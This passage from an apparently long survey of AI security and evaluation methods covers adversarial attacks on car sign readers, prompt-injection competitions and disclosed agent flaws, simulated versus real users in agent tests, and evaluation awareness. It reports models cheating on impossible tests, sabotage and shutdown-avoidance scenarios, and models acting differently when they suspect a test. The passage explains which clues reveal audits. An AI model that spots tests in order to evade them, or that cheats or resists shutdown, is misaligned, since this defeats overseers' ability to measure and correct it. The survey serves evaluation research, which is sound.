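The zero result also depended on the car's settings. When Wang and colleagues varied the tracker and the braking strength, one of the original attacks caused violations in 18% of runs at 35 mph. One older attack, a printed T-shirt designed to hide a pedestrian from the detector, led to collisions in about 47% of runs before any redesign and about 82% afterwards.

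The simulation may also have overstated the car's resistance to the attack. It deleted detections independently in each frame, but consecutive frames look almost the same, so real misses probably come in runs. In one setting, the tracker drops a sign after six missed frames in a row. If the detector misses 60% of frames independently, it will miss all of any given six frames only 4.7% of the time. If the misses come in runs, six in a row will be much more common.

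### Academic attacks on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial car's sign recognition. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) later tested whether such attacks work on commercial cars in general. The researchers borrowed or rented four recent car models from popular brands and reproduced three published attacks that hide signs, developing each attack on two surrogate detectors. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read 25 mph speed limit signs (one read both), which gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park.

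Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked. The original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%, mostly between academic models. The reported rates also didn't rank the attacks correctly. The attack with the highest reported rate (89.8%) failed in all ten of its combinations, while the one with the lowest (18.9%) succeeded in one of ten.

Both successful combinations involved stop signs and the same car. They worked in all three runs, and every other combination failed in all three. Since repeating a run never changed the result, the study amounts to 30 results from four cars rather than 90 separate trials. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the US in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands.

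They also showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign, which means they store signs they have detected. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign only has to work once.

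Suppose the approach to the sign has m stretches, each long enough for the car to read and store the sign, and the attack works on each stretch with probability x. If the stretches are independent, hiding a sign succeeds with probability xᵐ and faking one with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. With x = 0.5 and five stretches, these probabilities are about 3% and 97%. A test that averages over frames would give 50% for both, which overstates the danger from hidden signs and understates the danger from fake ones.

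Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to success rates they had measured on six other detectors. The average success rate for hiding attacks fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, while the rate for the one fake-sign attack they compared reached 64.2%. They did not try fake signs on the commercial cars, so the prediction for fake signs, which is the more worrying one, is untested there.

The formula multiplies success rates, so it has the same weakness as multiplying the failure rates of filters: it assumes the results are independent. The same printed pattern is in view throughout the approach, so if it works on one stretch, it will probably work on the next. If it always worked on all five stretches or on none, the chance of hiding the sign would be 50% instead of 3%.

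Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed. The only car without this kind of memory resisted all six attacks on it, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Differences between the cars' detectors and the surrogates probably matter too. The low speed may also have helped the cars resist the attacks. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but only 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so in ordinary traffic it has fewer chances to read a sign before passing it.

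### Competitions to attack agents

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public competitions in which people attack AI agents for prizes. Government institutes and model developers sponsor the competitions. The organisers have published detailed results from two of them, one held in March and April 2025 and the other in late 2025.

| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Dziemian and colleagues |
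|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | 3.2% |

The similar rates don't mean that agents stayed equally vulnerable. The later competition used newer models, allowed only indirect attacks, and usually required the attacker to hide the damage.

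In the earlier competition, indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. A tester who uses only the chat box may therefore miss the easier route of attack. Participants also made every model fail at every task. This was no longer true of the best models by the later competition, where nobody made Claude Opus 4.5 fail in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

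Attacks often carried over from one agent to another. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the earlier competition, Zou says that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model, the share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation notes the same imbalance in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

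Many of the attacks failed even when replayed on the model they had originally worked on. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. An attack that works half the time will fail three replays in a row one time in eight.

### How much the test agents resembled products

Gray Swan built the agents in the 2025 competition from real models but wrote their instructions and simulated their tools. The late-2025 agents were more realistic. The coding scenarios used copies of real open-source projects and conversations based on transcripts from real coding tools. In scenarios where agents used other tools, a language model or a prepared script supplied the results.

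Attacks succeeded least often against coding agents, at 2.5%, compared with 3.1% for agents that operate a computer screen and 4.8% for agents that use other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the realistic transcripts may have resembled the models' safety training. Coding agents aren't necessarily the safest products, though, because they can do so much on a user's computer. A review of 100 production agents, covered in Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026), found that coding and computer-use agents were the most exposed.

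Participants in the late-2025 competition knew more than most real attackers would. They could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew which action they had to make the agent take, so Dziemian and colleagues call the success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks.

That seems too strong. The rates average over everyone who entered, including beginners, so a skilled attacker would probably do better. The organisers also turned off extended reasoning for most models, which could have raised or lowered the rates. They replayed attacks with and without reasoning on only one model, Kimi K2, and reasoning seemed to help, as 30% of the attacks succeeded with it and 35% without.

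Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) describe LLMail-Inject, a narrower contest that simulated only an email assistant. Participants could adapt their attacks during the contest.

Gray Swan held five more rounds between January and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from Reflection AI. In October, Gray Swan launched its largest contest yet, with $300,000 in prizes. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the public contests use models with their guardrails on, inside simulated environments. The Beam report describes the new contest's targets as "production agent harnesses". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, so these agents should be closer to shipped products than the earlier ones, although the files and accounts they can reach are still simulated.

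### Flaws confirmed in live products

When someone finds a flaw in a released product, outsiders can rarely check whether earlier tests missed it, because companies publish little about individual tests. In 2025, for example, researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes it as an indirect injection that could extract data without the user doing anything. The public doesn't know whether Microsoft had tested for anything similar.

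In an earlier published test of Claude Code, Trajectory Labs, a firm hired by Anthropic, ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each against Claude Opus 5 in Auto Mode, and none of the 720 attacks succeeded. An Anthropic employee said that the product's layered defences could reduce the success rate of unseen attacks to about zero. In August 2026, wunderwuzzi reported a targeted attack on the same model and mode that succeeded 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

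The two results are compatible, although the firm's earlier test did miss a serious failure. Ten runs of one scenario are largely repeats, like the three runs past each traffic sign, so the firm's test covered something closer to 72 attacks than 720. wunderwuzzi set out to beat this particular product and needed only one attack that worked. That attack succeeded 60% to 80% of the time, but this rate doesn't measure how many other attacks would work.

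Some flaws lie outside what a test of the agent would examine. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covers a July 2026 disclosure about several shipped coding agents. The agents ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, but the weakness lay outside it, where other programs read what the agents produced. A tester who watched only the sandbox could have run thousands more attacks without seeing any harm, because the harm would have happened in another program.

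## How simulated users differ from real people

Competitions can supply hundreds of human attackers, but a developer can't recruit that many people to test every new version of a product. The developer can use simulated users instead, playing roles such as a customer returning shoes, a teenager in distress or a thief. Their conversations are good evidence about the product only if they behave like the people they replace in the ways that affect the result.

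### How a simulated user is built

A simulated user needs a goal, usually given as a short set of instructions. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, has 165 such sets, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In one, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the right keyboard isn't available, the customer will exchange only the thermostat.

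Many simulated users have a persona. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave their simulated users personas with nine attributes, including age, occupation and spending habits.

The model then writes each message after reading the conversation so far. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of simulated shoppers, expresses this as a probability distribution, P(Uₜ | U₁, A₁, …, Uₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁; C), where Uₜ is the user's next message, the earlier Us and As are the user's and agent's previous messages, and C is the user's goal and preferences.

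Finally, the simulated user needs a rule for when to stop. Wang and colleagues asked their simulated user after every reply whether the conversation should end, while Meshi and colleagues told theirs to quit if it felt "overly annoyed".

A simulated user can differ from real people in what it asks for, how it phrases things, how it reacts to mistakes and when it gives up. It may also show more knowledge than they would. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites earlier work in which simulated participants answered questions more accurately than people did.

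Wang and colleagues compared 1,856 simulated conversations with 2,124 real ones, in which 146 people planned trips, meals, gifts or a course of study. People were more likely to work through the problem step by step. The simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. The people talked to assistants from several companies, while the simulated users talked only to GPT models, which may explain some of the difference in behavior.

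### 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) report the largest comparison of simulated and real users on τ-bench in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three people for each task, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2, and τ-bench automatically scored its success from the final state of the shop's or airline's database.

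The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. A developer relying on that simulator would have expected a failure rate of 22.2% instead of 36.4%, or about 40% fewer failures than occurred with people.

Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to the simulators' habits. The table compares people with GPT-4o, one of the simulators. The last column is a match score, explained below, where 100 means the two rates are the same.

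| Share of the user's messages that … | People | GPT-4o | Match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| include a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. The person typed a name and postcode, gave other details only when the agent asked, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, wrote full sentences, supplied the details early and finished in three. In another task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do. An agent tested with simulated users like these rarely has to handle missing information or irritated customers. This may explain its higher success rate, though Zhou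 and colleagues did not vary the habits one at a time to see which mattered.

The people in the study may also have been easier to deal with than real customers. They were playing a role for pay, and had no money or travel plans at stake. Zhou and colleagues also kept only the conversations that passed screening by a GPT-5 judge. When they checked the judge on 51 conversations, it had rejected six of the 40 that a human reviewer considered good. If it tended to reject conversations in which people were curt or confused, the study understates the gap between simulated users and real customers.

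The automatic check is another weak point. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those it marked as successes. So the 63.6% figure doesn't measure how many customers would have been satisfied.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index (USI). They first give each habit a match score of 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H), where M is the habit's rate in the simulator and H is its rate in people. For polite messages, M is 49.0 and H is 15.3, so the match score is 48.

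The match scores are averaged within four groups of habits: communication style (D1), how much information the user gives and when (D2), asking for and giving clarification (D3), and reactions to errors (D4). The D4 score is the least certain because it counts words such as "useless" and "instead" anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

The fifth component is the calibration error (ECE). Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and find the gap at each level between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of tasks at each level. The last component, Eval, measures how closely a model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The index is the average of all six:

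USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest score, 76.0, which is the average of six component scores. When Zhou and colleagues compared groups of people with one another in the same way, the score was 92.7.

A high USI doesn't necessarily make a simulator good at predicting failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest USI of the 31, at 60.3, but its calibration error was only 8.1 percentage points, the same as between groups of people. GPT-5.1 had a USI of 73.5, but its calibration error was 17.2 points. A developer who wants to estimate how often an agent will fail would do better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though its messages look less like a customer's. This is partly because the index counts habits that may not affect the agent, such as how often the user types a dash.

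Even a low calibration error can hide false alarms and missed failures that cancel out, because it compares averages.

More capable models did not generally simulate users more realistically. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, below the older and smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7, and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below Claude 3 Haiku at 61.8. The GPT models were the exception, with scores rising from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. None of these models is current, so the ranking is a poor guide to which simulator to use now.

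*ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), Google's short summary of its own study, suggests that most models are bad at playing imperfect, easily frustrated people because developers train them to be helpful assistants. More training of that kind could improve a model's general abilities without making it any more like a customer.

Training a model to imitate people wasn't enough either. Zhou and colleagues included four small models trained to do this, which scored between 46.9 and 67.2. The agent succeeded less often with them than with people, apparently because the models had trouble following the tasks' instructions. A good simulator has to pursue a complicated goal while still writing with little apparent effort.

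### Which people the simulator resembles

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent's success rate depends on which model simulates the customer. They used GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 shopping tasks and changed only the simulator. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changed simulators between two tests could mistake this 9-point difference for an improvement in the agent. Some of the difference may be chance, since each figure averages only three runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may also have seen the tasks during training.

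The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person did four of 18 tasks on which the agent had succeeded 50% of the time with simulated users. The calibration error here is the average gap across six levels of difficulty.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
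| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated success rate was about right for speakers of Standard American English and more than 10 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap between the two dialects was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), although that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The dialect difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education and experience with AI. They can't separate dialect from race, because they recruited only White speakers of Standard American English and only Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Success rates did not differ significantly between countries.

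A test that used only the simulator would have missed many failures, and those failures would have fallen mostly on particular groups of customers.

The study also reports that simulated users make the hardest tasks look too hard. On those tasks, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans and never with simulated users. But this gap comes partly from how Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks. They counted a task as hardest only if the agent had failed it in all five simulated runs. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row, so new simulated runs would probably have produced some successes. The same selection effect makes the easiest tasks look too easy, but it can't explain the differences between groups of people, because the study compared every group with the same simulated results.

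Simulated conversations also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was responsible.

| Who played the customer | Agent at fault | Customer at fault | Both at fault | Another cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 48.9% | 40.0% | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| People | 24.5% | 62.2% | 11.1% | 2.2% |

A developer who read only the simulated failures would focus on the agent's own errors. With real people, failures more often happened because the customer misunderstood something or left something out, and a better agent might have noticed and asked.

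### Making simulators more realistic

The simplest fix is to tell the simulator to act more like a person, but this has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and its overall USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulator a name and home city from a particular country. This reduced the calibration error by 7.9 points for Indian participants but increased it by 8.6 points for Kenyans.

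Models may also exaggerate instructions about behaviour. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the instructions described a customer as extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B added stage directions such as sobbing, while GPT-4o only wrote that it was upset. The difficulty of a test with that customer would therefore depend on which model played the part.

Zhu and colleagues instead copied real people's writing habits. They used GPT-4o to write 7,275 profiles from conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI models. Each profile has up to 15 instructions about how to write, such as using "hmm" to show hesitation, with examples from that person's messages. The simulator gets the customer's goal separately, so that the profile affects only how the customer writes.

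The test of the profiles used 600 real conversations, with the simulator pursuing the same goal as the real user in each. To keep the test fair, any examples taken from the conversation under test were removed. GPT-4o then judged whether the simulated and real users matched on five traits. The profiles raised the average match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%.

That average combines uneven results across the five traits. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time with or without a profile. For the other four traits, the match rate rose from about 7% without a profile to 33% with one, so about two-thirds of the comparisons still didn't match. GPT-4o wrote the profiles, played the users and judged the results, so some of the improvement may come from it characterizing style the same way at each step.

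With the profiles, the agent's success rate on τ-bench fell by an average of 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 points on shopping tasks across six simulator models. Individual changes ranged from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3.

Some of the new failures look like they could happen with real customers. A simulated customer with a terse profile asked the agent to cancel "the reservations as listed" without naming them, and the agent cancelled four bookings instead of two. But others were the simulator's mistakes. In one task, the customer was supposed to demand a refund five times and never agree to a cancellation, but a simulator with a hesitant profile agreed the first time. A lower success rate therefore doesn't prove that a test has become more realistic.

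Meshi and colleagues tested reactions more directly by paying 897 people to shop for clothes with an AI agent and secretly giving some of them a deliberately unhelpful one. They collected 4,146 conversations and then compared three simulators. One had only written instructions, another looked up three similar human conversations before each message, and the third was trained on the human conversations.

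The two simulators that used human data behaved more like people on most measures. Even when that data came only from people who had used the good agent, both simulators showed more frustration with the bad agent and accepted fewer of its recommendations, as people did, while the simulator with only instructions stayed polite and patient. This test matters because developers want simulators for products that nobody has used yet.

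None of the three simulators could pass for human. A trained classifier told simulated conversations from real ones with 99% accuracy, and a simple program that looked only at words and pairs of words reached 92%. A model under test might be able to detect the difference too, and change its behavior as a result. If its behavior doesn't change, the simulators' odd wording may matter little to the test. Meshi and colleagues do not settle how realistic a simulator needs to be.

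### Ordinary users and deliberate attackers

A developer testing how a product handles ordinary users usually wants to know how often it fails, so the mix of simulated users must match the mix of real ones. Suppose an agent fails with 10% of patient customers and 40% of impatient ones, and a fifth of customers are impatient. The real failure rate is 16%, but a test that simulated only patient customers would find 10%, even if each simulated customer was realistic.

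Tests for deliberate attacks first need to establish whether anyone can make the product fail, and with how much effort. A simulated attacker has to find the failures a skilled and persistent person would find, even if it isn't typical and doesn't sound human.

Most of the research that compares simulated users with people measures whether an agent completes tasks for cooperative customers. Zhou, Seshadri, Meshi, Zhu and their colleagues did not ask anyone to attack anything. Their results are useful for estimating accidental failures, such as an agent cancelling the wrong booking, but provide little evidence about how well a simulated attacker represents a real one. They do suggest checking whether a simulated attacker gives in as easily as the hesitant customer in the refund task, because such an attacker would miss failures that a stubborn person would find.

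Tests of how chatbots treat people in mental distress fall between these two cases. The users mean no harm, but a rare failure could be very serious, so a developer needs to know both what can go wrong and how often. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) used Petri to test nine chatbots with 30 simulated users, each combining a psychiatric vulnerability with a reason for talking to the chatbot. These users were designed to stress the chatbots and were not calibrated to real patients, so the tests can reveal dangerous replies but not how often patients receive them.

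Only small checks have tested how realistic these simulated users are. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots with simulated adolescents, four clinicians assessed 10 conversations. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), five of the project's own experts rated the simulated users.

Clinicians may not be the right people to judge whether simulated users are realistic. *VERA-MH* (2026), another mental-health test, notes that clinicians may be most familiar with transcripts of talk therapy, whereas people are usually much more direct with chatbots. Comparing the simulated conversations with real chatbot conversations would be a better check, but the real ones are private and hard to obtain.

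### What human and automated attackers find

In an early comparison, human testers were much more successful than automated attacks. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced testers to attack versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. Up to three testers attempted each of 240 harmful requests, with up to 30 minutes per tester. Their success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined, depending on the defence.

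But the people could hold a conversation, while the automated attacks used a single message. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn, so the study can't separate human skill from the advantage of a longer conversation. Automated attackers can now hold conversations too, as in the search by Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues. A fair comparison would give both sides the same number of turns and a similar budget.

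Li and colleagues also found that tests with automated attacks could produce the wrong ranking of defences. One defence had resisted every automated attack in its developers' tests, yet people beat it more often than they beat another defence that had done worse against automated attacks.

*The Attacker Moves Second* compares people with an automated search on the same 29 scenarios, although these involve prompt injection rather than long conversations. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario. The human result combines attempts by many people, usually fewer than 500 per scenario. If 400 people each had a 1% chance, at least one would succeed about 98% of the time.

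Individuals had less of an advantage over the search than the crowd did. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search. The search had only one run per scenario, and several runs might have found more attacks. It roughly matched a strong individual but not the crowd, which matters because a popular product has to withstand attacks from many people.

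*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed attempts at a set of AI security challenges and found that those using some automation succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual attempts. However, participants chose their own methods, and the 3–5% who used automation may have been more skilled than the rest, or used it on challenges that suited it.

People and automated attackers also each find failures that the other tends to miss. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), people often fail to discover the unnatural strings that a program can find by using a model's weights. Those strings often don't work on other models, as the transfer studies showed. Automated methods had tended to miss some strategies that people invented, including multi-turn attacks, and these strategies transferred well once found. Li and colleagues'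 automated attacks also had more trouble than people with certain kinds of request, such as those involving harassment or bullying.

The gap in multi-turn attacks has probably narrowed since then, now that automated searches can produce whole conversations. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* also cites evidence that the most capable language models were about as good at attacking as experienced human testers. But automated attackers still depend on strategies that their designers supply or their search finds. A developer who can afford only a few human testers should therefore have them look for new strategies rather than repeat attacks that a program can already produce.

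## When the model recognises that it is being tested

A model can recognise that it is being tested from several clues, including odd wording from a simulated user. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

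Recognition distorts a test only if it also changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of conversations when it suspects nothing, but in only 2% when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 60% of test conversations and 5% of real ones, it will misbehave 5.2% of the time in the test and 9.6% of the time in deployment. In general:

test rate − real rate = (share of test conversations where the model is suspicious − share of real ones) × (misbehaviour rate when suspicious − rate when not)

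Here the difference is 0.55 × −8, or −4.4 percentage points. If suspicion raised the misbehaviour rate to 30% instead, the test would measure 22% when the real rate was 11%. The error disappears if the model is equally suspicious in both settings, or if suspicion doesn't change its behaviour.

### Three measures

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises tests is to show it a transcript and ask whether the transcript comes from a test. This measures whether the model can recognise a test when asked, which it may not do unprompted.

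Researchers can also search the model's answers and written reasoning for unprompted remarks about being tested, but this misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) treat the rate of unprompted remarks as a lower bound on awareness, and the rate at which the model says it is being tested when asked as probably closer to an upper bound.

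Neither measure shows whether suspecting a test changes the model's behaviour. Researchers can compare runs in which the model voiced suspicion with runs in which it didn't, but the scenarios may have been odder in the first group, which could also explain a difference in behaviour. They can make the test more realistic, but that may also change the task. They can also use steering, which means altering the model's internal representations, to suppress the suspicion, but this can have side effects.

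### GPT-5.2 in tests and in real use

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in traditional tests, in real ChatGPT conversations, and in replayed conversations, where the model wrote a new reply to a real user's messages. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and classed it as a test or real use. Monitoring models searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for signs that it suspected an alignment test, and for any thoughts about how its work would be graded or overseen, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

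| Conversations | Classed as a test when asked | Voiced suspicion of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.89–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

The copies recognised the tests largely from obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations they mistook for tests came mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Replayed conversations scored about the same as real ones because their user messages are real and contain few of these clues.

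The 26.8% figure for scheming tests comes mostly from one test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts. GPT-5.2 voiced suspicion in 43.68% of those 6,000. It voiced none in eight of the other 14 scheming tests, although the copies recognised more than 99% of the transcripts from those eight as tests. So when a model voices no suspicion, a developer can't conclude that the test looked real.

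Williams and colleagues also had a monitor rate, from 0 to 4, how much the model's voiced suspicion influenced its decisions. The average was 1.14 in the scheming tests and below 0.001 in real use. But the monitor relied partly on the model's written reasoning, so it could underestimate the influence of suspicion the model didn't write down.

### Making Petri's audits more realistic

Petri is especially likely to leave clues that the model is being tested, because its auditor plays the user and makes up every tool result. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes clues in the environment, such as a tool result that looks fake, from clues in the task, such as an unusual chance to sabotage safety research. A tester can remove clues in the environment without changing what the test is about.

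Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter that checks each of the auditor's actions and requests a rewrite if one seems implausible. The developers also rewrote the scenarios. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced voiced awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%, but this figure doesn't measure how much unvoiced suspicion remained.

Kissane and colleagues had a judge model read two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and pick the more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit. If it can't tell the two apart, the win rate will be about 50%. This measure doesn't depend on whether the audited model's output mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test.

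The main experiment tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cheat at programming. In five scenarios, the user asked it to fix a bug without changing the project's automated tests, but one of the tests was impossible to pass with an honest fix. The win rate mentioned earlier rose from 4.6% to 32.8% once the auditor had real system prompts, tools and codebases. The judge also became much less likely to give "too clean" as its reason for identifying an audit.

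The rate of cheating did not change significantly. Suspicion may not affect whether this model cheats, or the model may have been suspicious in both versions, since the judge still identified the audit in about two-thirds of pairs. Kissane and colleagues also point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which setting it is in. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for cheating, cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but the uncertainty was large.

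Some tasks look like tests no matter how realistic their surroundings are. In one scenario, the model learned that its operators were about to shut it down and had a chance to prevent it. Adding real resources alone left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the resources as well raised it only to 19.3%.

More lifelike messages don't solve this problem either. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor examples of real users' prompts for its sycophancy audits, but this helped little. In a companion experiment, they let the auditor call a model that imitated such prompts. This raised the win rate for the opening message alone from 23% to 47%, but did not make whole audits more realistic. The judge still detected the harmful subject matter and the conversations' neat escalation.

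The best early result came from Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. They worked out how Claude Code sends its instructions and tool calls, and built an imitation of it on top of Petri. They then re-created tasks from Claude Code sessions run by the institute's staff and asked three Claude models to tell the re-creations from the originals. Two did worse than guessing, and the third, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But all three could pick out the audits that offered a chance to sabotage safety research, often because the stakes were so high.

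Souly and colleagues argue that clues in a task that suggest a test may not matter if the same tasks occur in deployment, because the model would be just as suspicious there. Kissane and colleagues found some evidence for this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged real conversations with harmful requests to be more test-like than harmless ones, and voiced suspicion in roughly 1% of its replies to the harmful requests. Tests of how a model handles harmful requests should therefore be compared with real harmful requests rather than with all real traffic.

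Newer models seem harder to fool. Ahlqvist and colleagues re-created 50 real coding tasks, and no single technique raised the win rate to 20% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 as the judge. This means the judges identified the re-creation more than 80% of the time, even though the tasks were ordinary. The two studies used different sessions and set-ups, so the difference between their results doesn't prove that the models improved. But in one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, each model judged audits of itself, and standard Petri had a win rate of 66% with Claude Haiku 4.5, 12% with Sonnet 4.6 and 3% with Opus 4.7. Haiku, the least capable of the three, found the audits more realistic than real use.

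In Ahlqvist and colleagues' method, a copy of the target model criticises each action the auditor plans. The auditor rewrites the action, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. In their main experiment, the auditor developed four drafts in parallel, with two rounds of criticism for each. For coding audits, they also ran the target inside real agent software, such as Claude Code, instead of an imitation. Combining the two techniques gave the highest win rates on their coding scenarios, but these were still below the 50% that would make the audits indistinguishable from real use.

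Realism also competes with other uses of the same computing budget. When Ahlqvist and colleagues let the auditor take 235 turns instead of 30 and try several lines of attack, the worst resulting conversation was more worrying than the ones from the realistic audits, but much less realistic. A developer who only wants to discover possible failures might prefer the extra attempts, but realism is needed to learn how the model behaves when it does not recognise that it is being tested.

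*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) takes another approach and starts the audit with a transcript of a real, harmless coding session, so the auditor doesn't have to invent the history.

### Does suspicion make models behave better or worse?

Researchers often assume that a model will behave better if it suspects it is being tested. Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware* cites evidence for this from a Claude Opus model, which misbehaved less when it voiced suspicion and more when researchers used steering to reduce that suspicion. The steering result is relatively direct evidence because the scenario stays the same, although side effects of steering might also cause misbehaviour.

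Ahlqvist and colleagues' realistic audits gave mixed results. The last column shows the change in a judge's overall score for worrying behaviour.

| Model | Win rate, standard Petri | Win rate, refined audits | Worrying behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | rose |
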